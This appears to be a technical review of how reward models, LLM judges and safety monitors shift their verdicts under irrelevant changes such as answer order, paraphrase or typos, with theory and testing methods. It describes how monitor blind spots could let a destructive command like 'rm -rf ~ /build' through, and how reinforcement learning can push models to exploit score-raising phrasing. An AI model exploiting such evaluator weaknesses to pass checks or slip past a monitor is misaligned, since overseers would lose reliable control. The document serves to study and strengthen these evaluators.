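# Robustness of learned monitors and reward models to irrelevant input changes

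## Learned evaluators, invariance and equivariance

A learned evaluator is a model trained to give text a verdict or score. AI developers use learned evaluators to grade answers, train other models and block harmful actions, largely because language models now write more text than people could review. The verdict or score should depend on the content under review, but in practice it also changes with irrelevant details, such as which of two answers comes first in the prompt or which of two synonyms a question uses.

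*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example involving Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model (a model that scores responses). The model was among the best performers on RewardBench, a widely used test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. On one RewardBench question, replacing a few words with others of the same meaning sharply changed the model's scores for the two answers and reversed their ranking.

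Some other paraphrases in the same collection are so slight that a teacher marking by hand would not change a grade over them. For example, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and the answer "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin".

### Three kinds of evaluator

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual construction, which starts from a pre-trained language model. The model processes the prompt and response together and produces a vector of numbers at every position in the text. The score comes from the last position alone. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe throws away the outputs at all earlier positions, in training and in use.

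Developers use that number in two ways. They can generate many responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, as Wu and colleagues do with 64 responses at a time. Or they can train a language model by reinforcement learning, repeatedly adjusting it towards responses that score well. In this second use, the reward model determines what the language model learns, so *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats reward design as central to the result rather than as an implementation detail.

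A judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes a question and a candidate answer, placed in a fixed template, and returns a score. Many judges compare pairs instead. Their template holds the question and two answers labeled A and B, and the output is one of the labels or the probabilities that the model assigns to the two. Researchers use judges to compare and rank models. Judges also label training data. Pan and colleagues point out that ranking candidate answers by machine considerably reduces the cost of human annotation, but passes the judge's biases, including position bias, into the training signal. Some developers fine-tune a language model for pairwise grading and call the result a generative reward model. With respect to answer order, it belongs with the judges because both answers appear in one prompt.

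Safety monitors classify a user's request, a model's reply or an AI system's planned action as acceptable or unacceptable. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a monitor for a programming tool in which the language model Claude edits files and runs commands. Before each action, a classifier checks for risks such as mass deletion of files, leaks of sensitive data and malicious code. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude then has to find another approach. If Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, the tool eventually asks the user for permission. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier lets some risky actions through and blocks some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that this check is now the default on most of the company's paid plans, so the classifier's decision now often replaces a person's approval.

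### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models mostly learn from pairs. Human annotators, or a language model in their place, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. To turn the choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that observed preferences reflect those strengths with some noise. The chance that item 1 beats item 2 is its share of the two strengths:

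P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so the next step writes each strength as p = exp(r) and lets r take any value. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model supplies r. For each pair, training tries to lower the loss

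L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the annotator chose, y⁻ the one the annotator rejected, and r(x, y) the score the model gives to response y. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order influence training most.

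This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that the absolute value of a reward therefore has no meaning as a probability. A rewording that raises both answers' scores by three points preserves their ranking, but one that raises only the worse answer's score can reverse it. Wu and colleagues test mainly for reversals, though they add that large changes in the raw score may make reinforcement learning unstable even when the ranking holds.

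*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) takes correct ranking as a core objective and derives from it both the Bradley-Terry model and an alternative that uses ordinary classification. It calls this objective "order consistency", where "order" means rank by quality, not position in a prompt.

The loss also has no term that ties together the scores of two wordings of the same response. If the training pairs contain "Dolphin and shark", the score of "Shark and dolphin" is whatever the network happens to produce. Pan and colleagues point out that even a tiny edit yields a different string of tokens, probably one that was not in the reward model's training data. This helps to explain why scores can change so much under superficial rewording.

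### The swap condition

The mathematics of symmetry has exact terms for what an evaluator should do when its input changes in an irrelevant way. *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) defines a group as a set of transformations with a rule for applying one after another. Applying any two in succession has the same effect as a single transformation in the set, and the way a longer sequence is bracketed doesn't change the result. The set includes an identity, which leaves everything unchanged, and every transformation has an inverse that undoes it.

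For a judge that compares two answers, the relevant group consists of e, which leaves the pair unchanged, and s, which swaps the two answers. Applying s twice restores the original order, so s is its own inverse. The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into, so the orbit of (A, B) contains (A, B) and (B, A). Orbits grow quickly with more candidates, and a list of five different answers has 120 orderings.

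Write f for the evaluator, x for the input and g for any member of the group. Invariance means

f(gx) = f(x)

so that transforming the input does nothing to the output. Equivariance means

f(gx) = g f(x)

where the g on the right acts on the output. Transforming the input first and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then transforming its output. The sum of a list of numbers is invariant under reordering. Doubling every number in the list is equivariant, because a reordered list comes out doubled and in the new order.

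A pairwise judge should be equivariant in its label and invariant in the response that the label names. Suppose that A is the better answer. The judge should return "first" when shown (A, B) and "second" when shown (B, A), so its label changes with the order but points to A both times. Label equivariance and response invariance describe the same requirement, but mixing them up does harm, because a judge that always returns "first" is perfectly invariant in its label and completely useless.

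Judges that return probabilities allow a sharper statement. Let p(A, B) be the probability that the judge gives to the answer in first place when A stands first and B second. Its full output is then the pair (p(A, B), 1 − p(A, B)), one number for each place. Equivariance says that swapping the candidates must swap these two numbers, so the first-place probability for the input (B, A) has to be 1 − p(A, B). Hence the swap condition:

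p(A, B) = 1 − p(B, A)

A pairwise judge is equivariant to answer order if p(A, B) = 1 − p(B, A), where p(A, B) is the probability it assigns to the first answer, A, being better. A judge that gives 0.7 to the first answer in both orders violates this condition and picks a different winner each time. A judge that gives A 0.9 when A comes first and 0.7 when A comes second also violates it, since p(A, B) is 0.9 and 1 − p(B, A) is 0.7, but it picks A both times. The condition on probabilities is therefore stricter than requiring the judge to pick the same answer in both orders. If the judge may also declare a tie, a tie should remain a tie when the answers are swapped, and the probability of "first" in one order should equal that of "second" in the other. A judge that meets the condition can still be wrong, because it can pick the worse answer in both orders.

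Current judges violate the condition to very different degrees. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates almost no position effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong bias towards the second answer for Claude-Haiku-4.5. A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot violate it. Its preference probability is σ(r(A) − r(B)), and because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), swapping A and B gives exactly the complement. The Skywork model's reversal came from wording, so a rule about swapping candidates would not have prevented it.

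### How token order enters a transformer

The judges and reward models described above are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens of the text, where the weights depend on how well the vectors match. Attention alone does not depend on token order, so shuffling the tokens produces the same vectors, shuffled in the same way. The causal attention mask and the position encoding make the transformer sensitive to order.

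The causal attention mask stops each token from drawing on later tokens. Language models are trained with it because they learn by predicting the next token, which would otherwise be available in the input. When a judge model compares two answers, A and B, and A comes first, it computes its vectors for A without any information from B, but its vectors for B can depend on A. Swapping the answers reverses this. The verdict comes from the last token, which can draw on both answers, but the vectors for those answers have already been shaped by their order.

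The position encoding represents where each token is in the text. Rotary position embedding, a common form, takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle proportional to its token's position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), a study of language models that sort search results, suggests that attention with this encoding often fades as the distance grows. If so, a judge's last token would give more weight to the second answer, which is nearer. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises research on an opposing effect, in which the opening tokens of a text absorb a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. It is therefore hard to predict from the architecture which answer will benefit.

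The size of the effect is no easier to predict. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a multiple-choice exam with the correct option in each of the four positions. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the correct option moved from (A) to (B). For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap between the best and worst positions was 3.4 points. The task was question answering, not judging, but the results show that a transformer can depend heavily on position or hardly at all.

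An evaluator should be sensitive to the order of words inside each answer but not to the order of the answers. If it ignored word order too, it could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Li and colleagues therefore write the prompt as a question followed by K whole segments, and permute only the segments. Formally, they require average accuracy to stay about the same under every permutation. This is weaker than f(gx) = f(x), which has to hold for each input separately. For example, a judge could be right on 80 cases out of 100 in either order, but on a different 80 each time.

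### Changes that should alter the verdict

An evaluator that gives every response a score of zero is invariant to every change, so invariance is only useful if the evaluator also responds to changes that matter. Wu and colleagues define robustness as consistency under changes that preserve meaning, and sensitivity as the response to changes that alter it. The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to which of the two applies. Suppose that, for the earlier question about ocean animals, one answer names two species and another names three. Rewording the whole question as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" should not affect the verdict, but replacing only the word "two" with "three" should reverse it.

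Many changes are harder to classify than these clear cases. One of Wu and colleagues' changes puts ten quotation marks on either side of the prompt and of each response. This preserves the meaning, but a grader could fairly take marks off for style. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the change to both responses and require only that the ranking stay the same. *Inside the Unfair Judge* requires the expected score to stay the same if a transformation preserves the facts and logical structure of an answer. It uses the expected score because a judge that samples its output can give different scores to identical inputs. This criterion suits a judge of correctness, but a judge that also assesses tone or clarity should react to some changes that leave every fact in place.

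Paraphrase also fits the mathematics less well than reordering does. Reordering is exact and reversible, and all the orderings of a set of candidates can be listed, whereas the paraphrases of a sentence cannot. Small shifts in meaning also add up over repeated paraphrasing. When Wu and colleagues translated text into Spanish and back five times, the answer "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" became "Common incidences of sharks, whales and dolphins from the ocean", and no reverse step recovers the original. The equation f(gx) = f(x) can still express what one wants from a paraphrase, but the guarantees that come with a group do not automatically apply.

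Most irrelevant changes arise without anyone trying to fool the evaluator. *Reward Auditor* (2025) traces them to unintentional noise in what users type and to variation in the style of model responses. Wu and colleagues simulate neighbouring-key typos, speech recognition errors, and the look-alike characters that can appear when software extracts text from scanned pages. Candidate order can vary without any error, because a prompt that contains two answers has to put one first.

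Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand, without reference to any particular model, and they expect that an attacker who optimised changes against a specific model would cause larger losses. Reinforcement learning can apply similar optimisation pressure without an attacker. Training moves the model towards whatever raises its score, so if an irrelevant turn of phrase raises the score, the model will use it in more of its answers.

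## Deciding which changes should not alter the verdict

A developer who wants an evaluator to ignore irrelevant changes first has to decide which changes are irrelevant. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines the distinction using an oracle, which is a human decision-maker or an ideal function that always gives the correct label. A change to an input is semantic if it alters the oracle's label and a nuisance if it doesn't. No developer can consult an oracle on every input, so they need a written specification of which changes are irrelevant. If the specification lists too few, the evaluator's verdicts will keep shifting for no good reason. If it lists too many, the evaluator will miss changes that matter, and a test that only counts shifting verdicts won't reveal the problem.

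### Exact, approximate and contestable changes

An exact change follows a fixed rule that guarantees the property being judged stays the same, so nobody has to check individual cases. Swapping the order of two candidate answers is a simple example, because the text of both answers stays the same. Renaming the variables in a working program is harder to classify. If every use of a name changes consistently, the program computes the same results, so a judge of correctness should ignore the change. But a judge of readability should take it into account, because "total_price" is more informative than "a". Wu and colleagues note that code minification, which shortens variable names and removes unnecessary spaces, preserves a program's function but worsens its style. Renaming is therefore exact only with respect to behaviour, and the specification has to state which property is being judged.

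Approximate changes are meant to preserve meaning and usually do, but any one of them can fail. They include paraphrase, back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) and typos. "Pcean" for "ocean" in an answer about sea animals is easy to judge, because any reader can recover the word. Typos in commands are much harder to judge. The command `rm -rf ~/build` deletes one folder called "build", whereas `rm -rf ~ /build`, with one extra space, deletes the user's whole home directory. A monitor trained to ignore stray spaces could treat the two alike.

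*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) warned that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) adds that two different texts, unlike two images, are never indistinguishable, and concludes that researchers must state the constraints an edit has to meet and align them with human judgement. In its experiments, a model's accuracy fell after training on examples from TextFooler, a program that fools classifiers by replacing words with near-synonyms under loose constraints, but not after training on examples from a version with adjusted constraints.

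Automatic filters can catch some of the edits that change a text's meaning. When Wu and colleagues back-translate a text or delete a random word from it, they keep the result only if a sentence-similarity model scores it at 0.7 or more against the original. Such a filter might still pass a sentence that has lost the word "not", since nearly all its words remain. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a benchmark for models that score a robot's performance against a written instruction, checks directly whether paraphrases keep the original meaning and discards those that don't.

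A perfect filter would require a perfect solution to the evaluator's own task. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that building a distance measure that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If such a measure existed, anyone with a labelled example of each class could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

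A change is contestable when people can agree on what changed but disagree about whether it should affect the verdict. Common examples are changes in tone, stated confidence, layout and length. Tone is usually easy to recognise as contestable, because friendliness matters in a customer-service reply but not in a solution to an equation. Stated confidence is harder to recognise. "This mushroom is probably safe to eat" makes a different claim from "This mushroom is safe to eat", so a judge of factual accuracy should treat them differently, even though the first may look like a gentler version of the second.

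One way to settle contestable cases is to list what should count and treat everything else as irrelevant. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) assume that the correct reward for an answer depends only on the question and on a few attributes that determine quality, such as factuality and relevance. They use a language model to list these attributes for each task. They treat other properties, such as length and formatting, as irrelevant even when these correlate with people's preferences in the training data. Developers therefore don't have to foresee every irrelevant property, of which there may be many.

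Attributes of a response tend to change together. Srivastava and colleagues note that length can change along with clarity. If an editor makes an answer clearer by cutting half of it, a judge that scores the shorter version higher may be correctly responding to the clarity. A rule to ignore length should therefore apply only when clarity and content stay equal, and many real edits will not meet that condition.

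### Verdict, score and ranking

An irrelevant change can leave a ranking valid while giving a good reason to change the scores, as with the quotation marks that Wu and colleagues put around both responses. A reward model that gave the two answers 6 and 4 points could fairly lower them to 5 and 3, but it would have no reason to reverse their order, because both have the same flaw. Write x′ and y′ for the changed versions of the prompt x and the response y. A score-preserving change requires

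r(x′, y′) = r(x, y)

for every response, whereas a ranking-preserving change requires only that

r(x′, y₁′) > r(x′, y₂′) exactly when r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂)

The weaker condition makes sense only if the change does similar damage to both responses. If the quotation marks surround only the better answer, a large enough style penalty could justify ranking it second. The damage can be unequal even when both responses undergo the same change. Wu and colleagues treat minification as degrading the style of both programs equally, but a long program with many descriptive names loses more readability than a one-line program. If the two programs are nearly equal in quality, that difference could justify reversing their ranking.

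Safety monitors usually reach a verdict by comparing a score with a threshold, so each score must also stay on the same side of that threshold. Suppose a monitor blocks any action scoring 0.5 or more. If a change lowers two scores from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.1, their ranking stays the same, but the monitor no longer blocks the first action. If another change moves two scores from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8, the monitor still blocks both actions, but their ranking reverses. Requiring every score to stay fixed would preserve both verdicts and rankings, but it would also prevent scores from reasonably reflecting style.

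How developers use the evaluator determines which part of its output should stay the same when an irrelevant detail of the input changes. Picking the best of 64 responses requires a stable ranking, while blocking actions requires a stable verdict. Reinforcement learning has the strictest requirement, a stable score, because the size of the reward affects what the model learns.

### The cost of a wrong invariance

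Suppose a specification requires a monitor to give the same verdict on five equally likely versions of a request, of which four are safe and one is unsafe. If the monitor answers "safe", it is wrong about one version in five, and if it answers "unsafe", it is wrong about four. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a monitor that answers "unsafe" with probability q has an expected error of (1 − q)/5 + 4q/5, which is smallest when q is zero. Any classifier that meets this specification therefore has an expected error of at least one fifth on these requests, regardless of model size or training data.

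The same reasoning covers any number of orbits, any set of labels and inputs of unequal probability. An invariant classifier gives a single label to each orbit O. Its best choice is the label that is correct for the largest share of the probability in that orbit, which leaves it wrong on the rest:

k(O) = P(O) − max over y of P(inputs in O whose correct label is y)

Here P(O) is the probability that an input falls in the orbit, and k(O) is the minority label mass. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit, so the errors add up:

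error ≥ sum of k(O) over all orbits

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also prove this bound for continuous inputs, with integrals in place of sums, and call k(O) the total dissent. A sufficiently flexible invariant model can reach the bound. In one of their examples, two inputs with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 share an orbit but have different correct labels. The best invariant classifier assigns both inputs the likelier one's label, so it is wrong 30% of the time.

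A safety monitor can fail seriously even when the bound is small. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests belong to four orbits like the one above and the other 980 are safe. The bound is then four errors in 1,000, and a monitor that reaches it is right 99.6% of the time but misses every unsafe request. The developer may prefer to weight the errors differently. If blocking a safe request has a loss of 1 and missing an unsafe one has a loss of 10, answering "safe" throughout a five-request orbit gives an average loss of 10/5 = 2 per request, and answering "unsafe" gives 4/5 = 0.8. The better invariant monitor then blocks all five requests, including the four safe ones.

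Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a built-in symmetry can relate to the task, and illustrate them by turning images of digits upside down. The symmetry is correct for a 0, because the label stays the same, incorrect for a 6, because it becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 never occurs in the data. Only incorrect cases contribute to the error bound.

Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits with a network that was invariant to quarter turns and reflections. A 6 and a 9 share an orbit under these transformations, so the network should give them the same label and get half of them wrong. Since 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the digits, its accuracy should not exceed 90%. It reached 92.5%, against 96.6% for an ordinary network, and nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from the 6s (63.1% correct) and the 9s (76.2%). They suggest that the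 network exceeded 90% because in some fonts a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6, so the two do not share an orbit.

Extrinsic symmetry, which turns real inputs into ones that never occur, is harder to assess. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) describes incorrect symmetry as necessarily harmful to learning but suggests that extrinsic symmetry may help. Wang and colleagues show that it can also hurt. In their robot sorting task, the left and right sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirror image of the scene never occurred. A control network with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for a network without it. Forcing an evaluator to ignore changes that never arise in practice may therefore make it less accurate.

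For scores, the minimum error of an invariant monitor is the variance of the correct score within an orbit, instead of the minority label mass. If the correct risk scores of the five requests are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best invariant score is their mean, 0.2, which has a mean squared error of 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 again lets the unsafe request through.

The main limitation that Wang and colleagues list is that calculating the bound requires knowing how likely each input is. The developer of a text evaluator can at best estimate the bound, by taking real inputs, collecting the versions that the specification treats as equivalent, asking people to label them and weighting each version by how often it occurs in use. This also works for paraphrases, even though they do not form a group in the mathematical sense, because the argument requires only non-overlapping sets of inputs, where all inputs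 in a set must receive the same verdict.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues found that trained image classifiers ignore details that matter. They built a network that can run backwards, so it loses no information about the image. Its output consists of the class scores and a remainder that plays no part in the classification. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. A similar attack on ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, showed the same weakness. They trace the problem partly to the usual training loss, which does not train a network to use further evidence once it can predict the label.

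Training for robustness can make this worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable to edits that change the correct label than classifiers without such training. Tramèr and colleagues then compared models with human labellers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One model was mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used an algorithm to alter 100 images within that limit, aiming to turn each digit into a different one. The model kept the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, agreement was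 12%.

The proof was valid, but it wrongly assumed that changes of this size never alter the digit. On the algorithm's images at the same limit that people had relabelled, a network without robustness training agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for the five robust models. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data reduced the problem without removing it.

The analogous mistake in a safety monitor would be a rule to ignore stray spaces everywhere, including in file paths. A monitor with this rule would get a perfect score on a test that inserted spaces and counted changed verdicts, but it would let through the command that deletes the home directory. The developer also needs test pairs in which a small edit changes the correct verdict.

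Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran both kinds of test on process reward models, which score each step of a piece of mathematical reasoning. Rewording the steps or making them wordier changed the scores of two such models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The researchers then replaced the question with an unrelated one but kept the reasoning the same. The score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B typically fell by about 0.8, as it should, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B mostly kept its high scores. With the rewording test alone, the two models would have seemed almost equally good.

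### Effects on confidence

A wrong invariance can also distort a model's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and expected calibration error is the average gap between the two. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, apply the error bound of Wang and colleagues separately to the inputs at each confidence level. Suppose a monitor reports 99% confidence on inputs that all come from orbits like the one with five requests. At most 80% of its verdicts on them can be right, so its confidence is at least 19 percentage points too high.

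The monitor could avoid this error by reporting 80%, but it would have to do so for all five versions, so a team that checked only low-confidence verdicts by hand would get no help in finding the unsafe one.

Berman and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on calibration error, but these can be loose. In one worked example, the lower limit is only 0.001. Their experiments better indicate how large the effect can be. On artificial data designed to show that harm is possible, an invariant network's calibration error reached about 25% when the symmetry was mostly wrong, and fell as more of the data fitted the symmetry. On galaxy images, where rotation really is irrelevant to the label, building in more rotations raised accuracy but did not steadily improve calibration. Developers should therefore check calibration separately, even when they have specified the right symmetry.

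### A specification for an imagined safety monitor

Suppose a monitor reads the commands and scripts proposed by a coding agent, together with the user's request. It gives each action a risk score from 0 to 1, blocks actions that score 0.5 or above, and queues them for human review, riskiest first. Its developers decide that the score should depend only on what the action would do and whether the user asked for it. They make one exception, which is that unreadable code may score somewhat higher because it is harder to review.

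For approximate changes, they allow the score to move by up to 0.05. That could lower an action's score from 0.52 to 0.47 and unblock it, so they also require the verdict to stay the same. Two scores could move towards each other by 0.05 each, so they require the ranking to hold only where the original gap is more than 0.1. The ranking column in the table assumes that the same change affects every action in the queue. "Free" means that the monitor must assess the changed input afresh.

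| Change | Class | Verdict | Score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which unrelated actions appear in the prompt | Exact | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold |
| Consistent renaming of variables, with readable names and the same behaviour | Exact | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold |
| Minification of scripts | Exact for behaviour, contestable for readability | May change from "allow" to "block" | May rise | Must hold |
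| Paraphrase of the user's request, with the meaning checked by a person | Approximate | Must hold | Within 0.05 | Must hold for gaps above 0.1 |
| Typo in a code comment | Approximate | Must hold | Within 0.05 | Must hold for gaps above 0.1 |
| Typo or extra space in a command or file path | Approximate, with a high risk of a new meaning | Free | Free | Free |
| Polite or curt tone in the user's request | Contestable, ruled irrelevant | Must hold | Within 0.05 | Must hold for gaps above 0.1 |
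| "Delete it" becomes "maybe delete it" in the user's request | Contestable, ruled relevant | Free | Free | Free |
| More confident assurance from the agent that the action is safe | Contestable, ruled irrelevant | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold |
| Blank lines between commands | Contestable, ruled irrelevant | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold |
| Harmless commands added around a harmful one | Contestable, ruled irrelevant | Must hold | Must not fall | Must hold |

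## Measuring sensitivity to irrelevant changes

Once a developer has specified which changes an evaluator should ignore, they can test whether it ignores them. The basic test is to run the evaluator on each input and an altered version of it, and count how often the verdict changes. Some verdicts change even when the input stays the same, so the alteration may not have caused every change counted.

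### The test procedure

The developer first collects labelled cases, which are inputs with a known correct verdict. For a pairwise judge, the better answer should come first in half of them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out that RewardBench stores the preferred answer first in every pair. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore get a perfect score if nobody shuffled the answers within each pair.

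The next step is to generate altered versions of each case, with one type of change per version so that the cause of a changed verdict is easier to find. Not every change applies to every case. For example, Wu and colleagues can shorten variable names only in programs. They leave out any case that a change fails to alter. Counting such cases as stable verdicts would make the evaluator look more robust than it is.

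The developer then checks that the original verdict is still correct for each version. Swapping two answers needs no check, but restyled or paraphrased text does. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested safety monitors on replies that a language model had rewritten as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who did not see the original labels labelled the rewritten replies again, and their labels matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases. Without such a check, a test can rank a worse evaluator above a better one. If 5% of the paraphrases change the correct verdict, a perfect evaluator has a flip rate of 5%, while one that misses all of these changes can have a flip rate of zero.

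The developer runs the evaluator on the originals and their changed versions with the same settings. The developer does both runs at about the same time, because providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. For a judge, the developer compares the answers that the judge's labels refer to rather than the labels.

Measuring how often a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers requires a rule for ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores a verdict 1 if the first answer wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. It counts a flip whenever the scores from the two orders are not negatives of each other, so a tie in one order and a win in the other count as a flip. *BayesJudge* leaves ties out of its count of order-dependent verdicts, which makes the two counts hard to compare.

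The last step is to run identical inputs several times, to find out how many flips would have happened anyway.

### Flips on identical inputs

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token, but rounding in the arithmetic and the way a provider batches requests can still change the output. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that temperature 0 made two OpenAI judges more consistent, but not fully consistent. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0 with caching switched off, because a cache returns the stored output for a repeated input, which would make any judge look perfectly repeatable.

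Repeated runs supply a baseline for the flip rate. Suppose that, on one pair, a judge picks answer A with probability a when A stands first and with probability b when A stands second, and never declares a tie. Two independent runs in the first order disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two in the second order with probability 2b(1 − b). One run in each order gives different winners with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the swap rate leaves

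a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] = (a − b)²

The flip rate under swapping minus the flip rate under repetition therefore equals the square of the order effect, a − b. This difference is zero only if order has no effect, but squaring makes a moderate effect look small. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the judge flips on 52% of swaps and 48% of repeats, a difference of 4 percentage points, although the swap changes the probability by 20 points. A developer who can read the judge's probabilities, or run it many times in each order, should estimate a − b directly. The same calculation works for a paraphrase, with a for the original wording and b for the new one.

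Published flip rates can measure different things. Yagubyan runs each comparison 50 times and defines the flip rate as the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict. The order of the answers also varies randomly between runs, so this rate combines the effects of random sampling and answer position.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their inconsistency score also mixes the two. They repeated the whole test ten times on each of two models, and the score barely changed. This is good evidence that the test is large enough, but it doesn't show that sampling contributes little to the score. On the test's 9,750 pairs, a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict and never declared a tie would score within about one percentage point of 50% nearly every time.

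### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, with no ties. It is right on 80 pairs when the better answer comes first, on 76 when it comes second, and on 65 in both orders. The judge is therefore right on 15 pairs only when the better answer comes first, right on 11 only when it comes second, and wrong on 9 in both orders.

Mean accuracy over orders is the average of 80% and 76%, or 78%. Worst-order accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in every order tested, is 65%. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes, (15 + 11)/100, or 26%. The accuracy drop is the accuracy before a change minus the accuracy after it, which is 4 points if the change moves the better answer from first to second place. The table compares this judge with two worthless ones. The coin's figures are expected values.

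| Measure | Judge in the example | Always picks the first answer | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over orders | 78% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-order accuracy | 65% | 0% | 25% |
| Flip rate | 26% | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong in both orders | 9% | 0% | 25% |
| Accuracy drop, better answer moved from first to second | 4 points | 100 points | 0 points |
| Share of verdicts for the first position | 52% | 100% | 50% |

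Mean accuracy does not distinguish between a judge that always picks the first answer and one that picks at random. The flip rate does, but it ignores correctness, so it counts the 9 pairs that the judge being tested gets wrong in both orders as consistent.

The accuracy drop leaves out flips that cancel out. Here 15 verdicts go from right to wrong and 11 go from wrong to right, so the drop reflects only the difference of 4. A drop can also be smaller because the model was less accurate on the original inputs. On safety questions, Wu and colleagues measured an average drop of 9.2 points for an ordinary reward model and 5.8 for one trained to score paraphrases alike. The second model was less accurate on both the original inputs (78.9% against 84.6%) and the altered ones (73.1% against 75.3%). It did better on the altered inputs in the other three groups of questions, so the training had some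 benefit, but the drop alone doesn't show whether a model is better on altered inputs or just worse on the originals.

The last row of the table can also mislead. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the share of verdicts for the first position and one half, which is 0.02 for the judge in the example. Under their protocol, developers should keep this figure below 0.10 for a highly repeatable judge. The judge in the example would pass even though its verdict changes on a quarter of the pairs, because its two kinds of flip nearly cancel out.

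Similarly, *BayesJudge* estimates almost no position effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 142 of the model's verdicts depended on order. Of these, 38 favoured the first position, 68 favoured the second and 36 fitted neither pattern. A report should therefore give both the flip rate and the direction of the flips, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) did. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls these two properties position consistency and preference fairness.

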